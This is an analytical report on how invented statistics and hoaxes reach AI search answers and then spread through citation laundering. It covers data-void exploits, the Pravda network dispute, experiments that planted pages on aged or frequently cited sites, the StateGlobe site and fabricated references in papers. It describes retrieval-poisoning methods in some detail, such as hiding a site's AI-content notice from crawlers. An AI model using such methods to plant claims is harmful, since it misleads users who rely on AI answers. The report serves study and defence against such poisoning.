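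Participants who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. Checking may expose weak answers, or people may check the answers they already doubt. Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. Another of their results supports this explanation. People who hovered over a random citation, and so could have seen that it was irrelevant, did not trust the next few answers any less. If checking had taught them something about the system, their later ratings should have fallen.

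Skipping the check can be quite reasonable. It is worth making only if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the figure is wrong, d the chance that the check would reveal it, L the loss from using a wrong figure, and c the cost of checking. Suppose the consultant thinks that 1 in 100 cited figures is wrong, and that a wrong one in her talk would cost her €500. Even a perfect check would save her €5 on average, so she will not spend ten minutes on it if she values that time at €10. She would if she thought 1 in 20 were wrong.

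A user who only opens the link has almost no chance of detecting a planted figure, because the linked page also gives 62%. Looking for the original survey would improve her chances but take more effort. The low click rates therefore understate the problem, because some of the few people who do click will come away reassured.

### Stakes, repetition and precise numbers

The participants in these experiments had little to lose. Ding and colleagues paid theirs $2 and Li and Aral paid $2.40, regardless of what the participants believed. Someone about to take a medicine or sign a contract has more to lose and should check more. But study participants know they are being watched, and Li and Aral's had been told that some of the information might be fictitious. This could have made them warier than they would be at home.

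Most of the outcomes are also ratings. Moving a slider from 7.7 to 8.1 differs from using a figure in a presentation, and participants didn't have to act on the answer afterwards. Li and Aral did measure behaviour, and found that people who trusted an answer more spent less time on it. But each extra point of trust was associated with only about one second less, on pages where people typically spent most of a minute, so the difference is weak evidence of how carefully they read.

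The headline and citation experiments each took place in a single sitting. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their participants again after a month and found that between 36% and 42% of the shift in opinion from talking to GPT-4o remained. Nobody had reason to repeat the arguments in the meantime, whereas people do repeat a successful false statistic. Danry and colleagues cite earlier research on the illusory truth effect, in which people believe a false statement more the more often they see it. If the consultant sees the 62% figure again in a trade magazine, she may find it more convincing, even if the magazine took it from her own talk.

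The AI systems in these studies are now old. Danry and colleagues used GPT-3, and Li and Aral collected Google's answers in January 2024. Newer models write better explanations, so their false explanations may well be more persuasive. They are also right more often, which gives users good reason to trust them and fewer chances to learn when not to. Both changes would tend to make users accept planted figures more readily, but these experiments cannot confirm that prediction.

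None of them varied how precise the number was, either. "62%" may convince people better than "most", because a precise figure implies that somebody counted. The nearest evidence is indirect. Li and Aral's random percentages changed how people rated an answer, and Hackenburg and colleagues' fact-heavy conversations changed opinions, but neither team compared a precise figure with a vague one. A direct test would give readers the same answer with "62%", "about 60%" or "most", and count how many repeat the claim a week later.

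## Invented pages in live AI search, 2025 and 2026

The invented 62% can reach the consultant mainly because there is no reliable figure to compete with it. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described such gaps, called data voids, in a 2019 report on search engines. A new page by an unknown author can rank first in a search if no newspaper, government agency or university has covered the subject.

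Golebiewski and boyd identified five ways people create or exploit these gaps. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) applied all five to AI search in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*.

| Type of void | How the gap arises | Example from search engines |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | People start searching before reliable reports exist | After a mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, in 2017, false claims blaming left-wing groups came out before official information |
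| New terms | Someone coins a phrase and writes the only pages about it | "Crisis actors", a phrase that conspiracy theorists spread after mass shootings |
| Outdated terms | Reliable authors stop using a term while people still search for it | Opponents of "social justice" came to dominate the results for the term |
| Fragmented concepts | Two phrases for one subject lead to separate sets of pages | "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" gave different results in 2018 |
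| Loaded questions | Reliable sources don't address the question in the form people ask it | "Did the Holocaust happen?" |

The question about Portuguese firms doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Its wording is ordinary and no news event prompted it. The subject is too narrow for anyone to have measured, which is probably true of many questions that call for a statistic.

A data void is often noticeable on a page of search results. The consultant might see a vendor's blog, a forum thread and an article about Spain, with nothing from Portugal's statistical office, and conclude that no good figure exists. An AI answer replaces that page with a sentence and a link. Guerra and colleagues argue that data voids are therefore easier to exploit in AI search than in an ordinary search engine. Some chatbots now add a warning when their sources are thin, and the argument is weaker for those.

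### The dispute over the Pravda network

In 2025, researchers disagreed about why chatbots were repeating Russian propaganda. Much of the dispute concerned the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that imitate legitimate news outlets. Because the network has few readers, some researchers suspected that it published in bulk so that AI models would learn its stories, a theory they called "LLM grooming".

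The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, was a leading proponent of this view. Freuden, Jankowicz and Marcus (2025) argued in *Bad Actors are Grooming LLMs to Produce Falsehoods* that even the latest reasoning models were vulnerable. The best-known figure came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots had repeated the network's false stories 33% of the time.

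Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less. They put 13 questions about Kremlin-linked narratives to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. The team reported in Al Jazeera (*Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?*) that 5% of the answers contained false claims and 8% referred to Pravda websites, mostly to debunk them. The references clustered around questions that mainstream outlets had covered poorly. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots had used these sites because better sources were lacking.

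The gap between 33% and 5% comes at least partly from the questions. NewsGuard based its questions on stories that the network had already spread, so its figure estimates how often a chatbot fails when a user asks about one of them, not how often ordinary users see Pravda's claims. The figure also does not show that the chatbots learned the stories in training, because a chatbot with web search could have found them just before answering.

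Alyukov and colleagues' results fit the data-void explanation better than the idea that bulk publishing changed the models themselves, which should have affected answers on well-covered subjects too. But 13 questions is a small sample, and a model could repeat a claim from its training without naming a Pravda site. The two explanations are also compatible, since bulk publishing could supply the pages that fill a void. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots and Russian state media, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids.

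Fact-checks can help fill a void by giving chatbots something to find besides the propaganda. In November 2025, a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried two of NewsGuard's questions, which concerned false claims that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump and that Ukraine's president had banned Trump's social network. ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checks, though two questions are too few to prove much.

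NewsGuard's other audits don't settle the dispute. Sadeghi (2024) reported a rate of 32% in June 2024 in *Top 10 Generative AI Models Mimic Russian Disinformation Claims*, but for stories from a different Russian operation, which used fake local news sites. The rate in NewsGuard's regular monitor of false news claims rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). That increase is worrying, but the monitor covers false claims in general, so it cannot show how much the Pravda network contributed.

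Chatbots did better in a newer audit, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). In July 2026, the US broadcaster and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

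They also failed less often than ordinary search engines, even though a page of search results needed only one relevant link that did not simply repeat the falsehood to pass. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, while Bing's usually did not. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context.

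Two of the answers involved numbers. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported totals seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, with no audited data behind them. A page of odd search results might have given the user a similar warning. Meta AI did less well with a claim that more than 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It credited the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation of the figure.

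NPR also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This supports Alyukov and colleagues' explanation. But Wack and other researchers also found that models do much better on such questions after fact-checks enter their training data, so false articles in that data could presumably make models less accurate. The audits give good reason to worry about data voids, but they do not show whether the Pravda network has changed what any model learned.

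### Two invented champions

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how little it takes to fill a gap in the information online. He spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website on the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, and ranked himself first based on a South Dakota championship that never took place. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) quotes his account of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tools then included his supposed talent in their answers to users.

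Schneier (2026) notes in *Poisoning AI Training Data* that Anthropic's Claude was the exception. The other chatbots were repeating the article within about a day, so they almost certainly found it through search rather than in their training data, as that title suggests. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's data show practically no searches on the subject. The lack of searches made the subject easy to dominate, but also meant that few people would ever see the false answer.

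Publicity about the hoax then gave AI search tools other pages to draw on. On 25 February, a reader commented on Schneier's post that Grok had called Germain the "self-proclaimed" champion and described his article as deliberately fake. Grok's answer still included the supposed winning total of 7.5 hot dogs, but presented it as part of a hoax.

A test made public in April 2026 used two sources instead of one. In *Or How I Learned To Poison The LLM Supply Chain*, Ron Stoner describes how he falsely presented himself as world champion of 6 Nimmt!, a real card game that has no world championship as far as he knows. He registered a website for about $12, posted a press release there about his victory, and added a paragraph citing the site to the game's Wikipedia article. The work took about twenty minutes. Several chatbots then named him champion.

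This is citation laundering in which one person wrote both the Wikipedia paragraph and the press release. One summarized the other, so their agreement added no evidence. A reader could have discovered this by following the citation and checking who ran the website. A system could also check the website's registration date, so Stoner goes too far in believing that a model has no way to tell such a site from a real source. The chatbots he tried evidently did not check the date or gave it little weight.

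The false paragraph had been on Wikipedia since early 2025, and somebody removed it within minutes of Stoner's account being published. He suggests that models trained while it was up may have absorbed his title permanently. He did not test this, and many web pages never reach a training set, although Wikipedia articles are more likely than most to be included.

These tests show that planting invented pages can work against major chatbots, but not how often, because neither account gives a success rate over many attempts. Each test also involved a question that hardly anyone would ask without knowing about the hoax.

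### One page in each of 56 data voids

Guerra and colleagues, at New York University Abu Dhabi, measured the success rate of invented pages. They wrote 90 false but harmless claims and kept 56 after discussing each one and checking what ChatGPT could already find. One was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red. They used a language model to expand each claim into a web page with distinctive invented details, such as a study by a fictitious professor, so that they could recognise the material if it turned up in an answer.

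They put 20 pages on a website that was more than six years old, 21 on new websites that they submitted to Google, and 15 on new websites that they left for search engines to discover. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of the 56 claims three times, in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers.

Planted material appeared in 156 of them, or 31%. The chatbot cited the page in 144 answers, used its content without a citation in 5, and only listed the link in 7. The location of the page made the biggest difference:

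| Where the page was | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established website | 78% | 38% | 52% |
| New website, submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% |
| New website, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages count answers in which planted content appeared, including any that cited a page to question it. Of the 149 answers that cited or used planted content, 40 (26.8%) included a warning or hedge, such as a note that the claim was unverified. The other 109, about 22% of all 504 answers, presented planted content without any caution.

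Planted material appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 34% of answers to excited ones, but these differences could be due to chance. Tone had a clearer effect on warnings, which accompanied 41% of the planted content in answers to sceptical questions and 16% in answers to neutral ones. The consultant would probably ask a neutral question, since she has no reason to be suspicious. Choosing a different chatbot made no reliable difference overall.

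The rate rose from 31% to 39% when questions included more of the planted page's vocabulary. Someone who has heard a false claim and looks it up in the same words is therefore more likely to have it confirmed. The researchers assumed throughout that the user already knew the key terms, so the 31% applies to people asking about a planted claim and is weak evidence about AI answers in general.

Statistics and references made pages more visible in the GEO study but had no detectable effect here. In a separate analysis of ChatGPT's searches on 282 difficult questions, Guerra and colleagues found that pages with statistics had about twice the odds of retrieval and 17% higher odds of citation. But after the researchers adjusted for other differences, the ten planted pages without statistics, references or similar features did about as well as the 46 that had them. Such features probably matter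 less when a page has few rivals. With only ten pages lacking them, the researchers could rule out a doubling or halving of the odds, but not a smaller effect.

Invented claims about recent events were the most successful. For example, all nine answers to questions about an AI summit in New Delhi cited a planted page claiming that green jackets there were coordinated political branding. A fabricated statistic could exploit the same weakness in the first hours after an election or an earthquake, when people want numbers and officials have not yet released any. But in all but one case the researchers used benign events such as trade fairs, and major news quickly attracts competing coverage.

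Every void in this study contained only one planted page. Several pages that agreed might be more effective, since they would look like independent confirmation. Guerra and colleagues therefore regard their result as a lower bound on what a coordinated campaign could achieve.

### Posts on websites that AI search already cites

An outsider can post on a website that AI search already uses instead of building one up. Liu and colleagues invented a concept that 8 of 10 AI search services cited within a week. They began by finding out which websites the services already used. In March 2026, they asked the ten services 120 questions in Chinese and English and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 different websites.

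The 20 most-cited websites received 20.5% of the citations from DeepSeek and 70.8% of those from Wenxin, a service run by the Chinese company Baidu. On average, about eight of a service's ten most-cited websites let ordinary users publish something. The researchers tested 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited websites and found that 15 had low or moderate barriers to both opening an account and posting.

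The AI company chooses which websites to rely on, but another company decides who may publish there, and neither necessarily checks whether a figure is true. The cited pages were not necessarily mostly user posts, let alone false ones. YouTube, for instance, hosts national broadcasters as well as anonymous accounts.

The researchers then published 27 articles on nine platforms. The articles covered an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion on an already widely discussed subject. Each contained distinctive phrases or numbers so the researchers could tell whether an answer repeated the content or only cited the page.

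| Topic | Services that cited the articles | Answers citing an article | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |
| Opinion on a familiar subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |

The percentages in the table are high partly because the researchers started counting answers for each service and topic on the day of the first citation, and left out services that never cited the articles. Over the full week, across all topics and services, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

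The services also differed in how often they repeated details from the pages they cited. Perplexity cited the articles about the invented concept in 37% of the counted answers, but never repeated any of the distinctive details. ChatGPT cited them in 35% and repeated a detail in 10%. Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, cited them in 86% and repeated a detail in 66%. A false figure on a cited page can mislead users only if the answer repeats it or they open the page.

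Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, in areas such as food, places and entertainment, to check that the result did not depend on a single topic. They published three posts about each. For nine of the ten topics, at least one service cited a post or repeated an invented detail, and for the most successful topic, eight services did. Across all 2,100 answers, with no days or services left out, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated an invented detail.

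The researchers deleted their original 27 articles on day 11, but Doubao was still citing some of them on days 12 to 15, possibly because of cached copies or slow updates to the search index. An AI system may therefore keep citing a false figure for several days after its publisher has taken it down, and a user who follows the link will find no page to check.

Liu and colleagues also looked at the trade in such posts and found 13 companies that offered to make clients more visible in AI answers. Most did this by monitoring answers and rewriting content, and some also distributed content across public platforms. The researchers bought a $14 package from one vendor to promote an invented medical imaging method with made-up measurements.

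Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five Chinese platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented details, which had not appeared in any AI answer before the purchase. This was one purchase, one topic and one chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how often such services succeed. But it shows that someone without technical skill can pay to have material planted, and that this vendor did not stop a fabrication.

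### Where planting failed

Competition from other material appears to be one of the main obstacles. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the opinion articles competed with a large amount of existing discussion. Seven of the ten services never cited them in the first week, and the three that did rarely repeated what was distinctive about them. By day 12, none of the services cited them.

The invented product had a similar problem, even though nobody had written about it before. People who ask what to buy are asking about a whole category, which includes many real products with reviews. The services could cite the planted article alongside other articles and leave its claims out of the recommendation.

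Liu and colleagues are cautious about this comparison because the three topics differed in the kind of question they called for as well as in competition, and each category had only one example. Guerra and colleagues did not test subjects with plenty of reliable material, partly because planting falsehoods there could harm real readers. They did attach one claim to the heavily covered Epstein case, and it appeared in only one of nine answers. Loaded questions about conspiracies also had the lowest success rate of their five types, perhaps because such wording makes models more cautious.

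NPR's audit supports the same conclusion. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise. Reporters had covered the attack, so accurate accounts were available.

As with training data, a false figure is probably harder to plant in live search when many pages give the true one. A false national unemployment rate would compete with many more correct pages than a false rate for beekeepers in one Portuguese district. No experiment here has tested this directly by planting one false number where the true value is well known and another where no true value exists.

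Some pages failed because the AI services never found them or passed them over. Guerra and colleagues put 15 pages on new websites without submitting them to Google, and none appeared in any of 135 answers. Liu and colleagues compared posts on frequently cited platforms with similar posts elsewhere, using five pairs of topics about little-known places. The frequently cited platform produced a result first every time. The most successful alternative needed 20 posts before anything appeared, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week.

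Publishing more articles on a good platform brought more citations, but with diminishing returns. A topic with one article on the Chinese portal Sohu received 24 citations across the ten services, and a topic with 20 articles received 128, about five times as many. Each article count used a different invented topic, so some of the difference may come from the topics. ChatGPT and Qwen cited none of the Sohu articles.

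Some services resisted particular campaigns for no obvious reason. DeepSeek cited none of the 27 original articles in the first week. Qwen ignored the invented concept, which worked on nearly every other service, but cited the opinion and the invented product from the first day. These differences may reflect which websites a service searches and how often it updates its index, so they don't necessarily mean that one service judges sources better than another. Someone trying to reach DeepSeek's users might succeed by publishing on another platform.

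### Websites posing as local news

In October 2026, NPR found a campaign of this kind affecting answers about a real election. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes the investigation, which NPR published four days before the US midterms. NPR asked ChatGPT 37 questions about candidates, mostly in competitive House races. In 19 of the answers, ChatGPT cited a network of websites that promote candidates, most of them Democrats. Seventeen of those answers cited a site that presented itself as a local news outlet.

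One of these was the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which describes itself as covering Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan. All 16 of its stories were about Sean McCann, a Democratic candidate. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in his district cared about affordability, it listed McCann first, credited him with the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the *Beacon*.

The security company VisionHeight linked the *Beacon* to 36 other sites. Someone had set up all 37 on 15 September, and registered all but one within eight minutes. The sites allowed access to the programs that AI companies use to collect pages, and offered plain-text lists of their articles, which most websites lack. Many articles were written as questions and answers. VisionHeight thought the operator might have used AI to write some of them.

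NPR could not establish who ran the network. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement, and one of the candidates, JoAnna Mendoza of Arizona, said she did not know who was behind it. Several other Democratic groups did not reply.

The investigation found more evidence of disguised sources than of fabricated facts. The sites posed as newspapers, but most were openly partisan, and they linked to material such as congressional voting records. A chatbot can still draw a misleading comparison from accurate pages. If one candidate has a website full of articles about his plans and his opponents have little online, he will appear to have the most detailed plan even if he doesn't. Reliable information about local races is often scarce online, which may be why ChatGPT cited one of the network's sites every time NPR asked about five candidates for city councils in Michigan.

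Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. Google's AI Overview did not mention them, and none appeared on the first page of Google's results. Earlier in October, at least one had appeared on that page, above the established election guide Ballotpedia. Google said it had found a breach of its policies in that case and acted quickly. NPR's later searches may therefore reflect Google's response as well as its usual ranking.

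NPR asked most questions only once, so 19 of 37 is a rough measure of how often ChatGPT would cite the network. NPR repeated one query five times after OpenAI responded that it takes action when people report problems. ChatGPT cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon* all five times, although only some of the answers still credited McCann with the most detailed plan.

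## How invented statistics gained respectable citations in 2026

A user who follows a link from an AI answer to a planted page can at least see that the figure comes from an unknown website. Citation laundering removes that clue when somebody copies the figure into their own document.

Suppose the consultant, like most users, doesn't open the AI's source, and puts the 62% in a report for a trade association. The association publishes the report on its website. A few months later, a bank analyst asks an AI system how many small Portuguese firms use chatbots. The search now returns the figure on two pages, the chatbot company's and the association's, and the model cites the association. The analyst copies 62% into a research note and credits the association, so the next AI answer can cite the bank.

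Only the chatbot company invented anything. Everyone else named a source, but their copies add no evidence. The consultant measured nothing and would have written 62% whether or not it was true, so her report should not change a reader's confidence in the figure.

AI systems may mistake copies of a single claim for independent confirmation. In its *GEO Experiment*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive traced a complaint about itself in AI answers, "high account manager turnover", to one 2018 review that several websites had copied. The phrase appeared 67 times in the agency's tests, and Seer believes the models treated the copies as corroboration. When Seer published its own staff retention rate of 79.2%, Perplexity cited it the same day, but those citations had disappeared by February. The rate may be accurate, but Perplexity's only source for it was the company itself.

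### The StateGlobe experiment

Stoner wrote both of the sources that made him a card-game champion. In an experiment that began in March 2026, strangers did the copying.

Metehan Yesilyurt works at Peec AI, a company focused on how visible businesses are in AI answers. He set up a website called StateGlobe that looked like a statistics portal, and had an OpenAI model fill it with figures on topics such as digital marketing and web technology in 200 countries. He calls every figure deliberately false. Some may have been close to the truth by accident, since the model was producing plausible projections for 2026, but nobody had measured or checked any of them.

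Yesilyurt has given different figures for the site's size and cost. In March, *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (2026) reported that the model had written 60,000 pages, one for each combination of 300 topics and 200 countries, in under half an hour and for less than $10. In October he gave the totals as 50,000 pages and about $50. The higher cost may include 15,000 list articles that he added later. Each original page had five main statistics, so even the lower count implies about 250,000 invented numbers. A site with a page for every topic in every country can also exactly match narrow questions that no one has researched, such as the consultant's.

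The program that OpenAI uses to collect training text began reading the site within minutes of the launch and made more than 29,000 requests in the first 12 hours. This doesn't show that any of the pages ended up in a training set.

Yesilyurt predicted that Google would drop StateGlobe, and it largely did. *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Google indexed nearly all of the site within a week, but that its visibility collapsed after two Google updates. Most pages that still appear in search results now appear only 5 to 20 times. ChatGPT, however, opened the site's pages about 72,000 times in 30 days.

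Seven months after the launch, Yesilyurt searched for his figures. In *Mon expérience GEO s’est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), he wrote that he found them in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic paper, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian community of influencers. The websites of the online shopping company Shopify and the delivery company DHL were among those that linked to StateGlobe. Yesilyurt calls this citation laundering. He says the data never became true, but "every citation made it look more trustworthy".

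### What Yesilyurt's numbers can support

| Measurement | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 72,000 page openings in 30 days | Requests from the program ChatGPT uses to read a page while answering | Whether the answer used or cited the page |
| More than 10,000 visits since March | Visits that Google's analytics tool attributed to ChatGPT | Whether the visitors believed or reused a figure |
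| More than 330 websites with links to StateGlobe | Sites with at least one link | Whether the linking page repeated a figure, and how its author found it |

ChatGPT can open a page without using its figures in an answer. In Chen and Koudas' tests, ChatGPT's model cited about 3 of every 26 pages it consulted. If that ratio held here, 72,000 openings would have produced roughly 8,300 citations in the month, and a single question can account for several citations. The visits are better evidence that ChatGPT showed the site to users, because people can only click a link they see.

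Other programs can also pose as ChatGPT's. Forrester, in *81.8% of My "AI Assistant" Traffic Was Fake*, found that only 6 of 33 apparent visits by AI assistants to a new website were genuine. In March, Yesilyurt guarded against this by comparing the internet addresses behind requests with those OpenAI publishes. The 72,000 figure comes from Cloudflare, which hosts the site.

All these measurements come from Yesilyurt's own accounts and tools, and outsiders cannot check them. His employer also has a commercial interest in the result, because companies that believe statistics attract AI citations are potential customers. Cornelißen notes that Yesilyurt's article for Peec AI ends with advice on preparing genuine statistics pages for language models. The experiment covered only ChatGPT, not Perplexity, Gemini or Google's AI Overviews.

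Yesilyurt believes that ChatGPT did most to spread the figures. That is plausible, but the bank's analyst could also have found StateGlobe through Google in its first weeks, or through a website that linked to it. Yesilyurt doesn't identify the academic paper or name the financial group, which makes it hard for others to trace how the figures reached them. His findings also support the early steps of citation laundering better than the last one, in which an AI answer cites the bank's note instead of StateGlobe.

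Not every mass-produced website did as well in ChatGPT as StateGlobe. GSQi's *When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow* describes National Today, which had published hundreds of thousands of AI-generated local news articles. After Google penalised it, it also lost many of its ChatGPT citations. OtterlyAI's *GEO Experiments* includes a test of 2,000 AI-written blogs, in which ranking in Bing, Microsoft's search engine, did not get them into ChatGPT. StateGlobe may have lasted longer because its pages had fewer competitors, but the three cases differ in too many ways to tell.

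### Leaving the site online

Yesilyurt says that nobody should publish fake content and that he meant the site as research. He acknowledges that none of the people whose questions led ChatGPT to his pages had agreed to take part.

There is a reasonable case for having run the experiment, because tests with a few harmless claims about hot dogs or card games could not have shown that invented figures can reach an investment note. Leaving the figures up after that discovery is much harder to justify, because more people encounter them every day and researchers learn little more.

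The site's warning was also poorly placed for the people most at risk. In March, the homepage told human visitors that AI had generated the content, but Yesilyurt hid this notice from AI companies' programs so that they would not discount the pages. ChatGPT therefore could not pass the warning on, and a user who followed a citation to a page about Brazil would not have landed on the homepage. Cornelißen reports that the site remains online and now carries a notice. The notice protects users of AI answers only if it is on every page, in text that a model can read.

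Others took down the false material they had published. Liu and colleagues deleted their original articles on day 11. The search consultant Lily Ray published a false story about Google, and Google's AI Overview repeated it. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray says she deleted the story after hearing from people who had seen it spreading through news feeds and websites that copy other sites.

If Yesilyurt deleted StateGlobe now, a reader who checked the bank's source would find a dead link instead of a warning. He could instead replace the figures on each page with a statement that they were invented, which would keep the links working and leave models no numbers to quote. Publishers would still need to correct the documents that already contain the figures, which they can do only if they know the figures were invented.

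### Bixonimania

StateGlobe's pages looked genuine, but when Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, invented a disease, she made the hoax easy to recognise. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, she and her team began publishing material about "bixonimania" in early 2024. Their two blog posts and two preprints (research papers put online before peer review) described it as an eye condition linked to computer screens, with symptoms such as sore eyes and pink eyelids.

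The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The preprints' acknowledgments included colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and Professor Ross Geller, a character in the sitcom *Friends*. According to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, the invented funders included the "University of Fellowship of the Ring". At least one preprint contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

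In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania, an invented disease, "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the disease. Some of the questions put to the chatbots mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light, so a patient who had never heard of bixonimania could have come across the diagnosis.

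Osmanovic Thunström wanted to demonstrate how training data shape a model's answers. But the chatbots were repeating her invention within months. That is quick if they had to wait for a new model to learn it, so at least some of them probably found it through search. The published examples also don't show how often the chatbots got it wrong.

*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* recounts that three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the preprints as legitimate sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal. The journal retracted their paper after the hoax came to light, and the preprint server removed both fakes. The researchers probably hadn't read the preprints properly, since anyone who had would have noticed the jokes, and the journal's reviewers missed the problem too. Until the retraction, someone who doubted a chatbot's account of bixonimania could have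 found apparent support in a peer-reviewed paper.

That case was unusually easy to resolve because the person who planted the falsehood wanted people to discover it. Someone who invents a disease to sell a treatment would leave out obvious clues, such as the mention of the Starship Enterprise, and would not admit the deception.

### References to papers that do not exist

Respectable publications also spread falsehoods that no one planted. For example, Hale reported in *A major KPMG report on AI* (2026) that a publication about AI by KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting firms, contained many hallucinations. A reader who takes a figure from such a report has good reason to trust the firm, even if a model made the figure up.

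The best measurements come from medicine. Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) audited the references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, and reported the results in *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet*. They call a reference "fabricated" if its title matches no existing publication, whether a person or a model invented it.

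Most references in these papers carry an identification number from PubMed, a database of medical research. A program compared each reference's title with that of the publication listed under its number. When the two did not match, the program filtered out formatting errors, and a language model screened out loosely worded titles of real papers. The program then searched four large databases for the remaining titles. If none of them had the title, the reference counted as fabricated.

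The researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references checked. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose tenfold, from about 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of fabricated references grew faster, from about 4 to 56.9 per 10,000 papers.

Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the program's precision at 91%, so roughly 9% of the references it flagged may not be fabricated. This error is too small to explain a tenfold rise. The researchers did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed. They also left out the 23% of references without a PubMed number, which were mostly websites, books and reports, so the true rate could be higher.

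The audit cannot show who or what invented the references. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* gives reasons to blame language models. The sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when text written with the new chatbots would have started to appear in large numbers, since papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. The false references also look like a model's work, with correct formatting, real researchers' names and titles that suit the subject. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated.

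Some of the fabricated references may come from paper mills, businesses that produce fake research for sale. Two authors, for instance, appeared on eleven papers in one surgical journal that together contained 15 fabricated references. Changes in how databases index papers could also have contributed to the increase. Carelessness with AI is probably the main cause, though the audit does not establish how many of the references people invented on purpose.

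Review articles, which shape treatment guidelines, had a 57% higher rate than other papers. "Most people assume someone is checking," Maxim Topaz told ThePrint. At the time of the audit, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers.

Hallucinated references can also undergo citation laundering. Dataconomy reports that later papers cite journal issues that never existed, which leads students and academics to accept those issues as real.

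### How careless errors hide deliberate ones

When fabricated references were rare, finding one was a stronger reason to suspect fraud. Suppose that a constant 2 in every 10,000 papers contain a deliberately invented reference. In 2023, about 3.5 papers in 10,000 had a fabricated reference, so deliberate cases would have made up more than half of them. In early 2026 the total was about 36, so deliberate cases would make up one in 18. An editor who finds a false reference today could reasonably assume that the author used a chatbot carelessly. A dishonest author can give the same explanation, and it would be hard to disprove.

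Topaz and colleagues recommend that journals check references automatically before sending papers for review. This would catch references to papers that don't exist, but it would miss StateGlobe's pages and the bixonimania preprints, which did exist when people cited them. It would also pass a link to a genuine research dataset that someone had altered. If journals advertise that they have verified every reference, readers may trust a planted source more.

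Fake studies can also hide among the growing number of papers that AI has partly written. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, a 2024 study, looked for papers containing either of two stock phrases that chatbots used at the time, one of which was "as of my last knowledge update". Of the 227 papers it retrieved, 139 appeared to have been written with undisclosed help from a chatbot. Nineteen of these were in established journals, 89 were in other journals, and the rest were student papers and working papers. More than half of the 139 dealt with health, the environment or computing.

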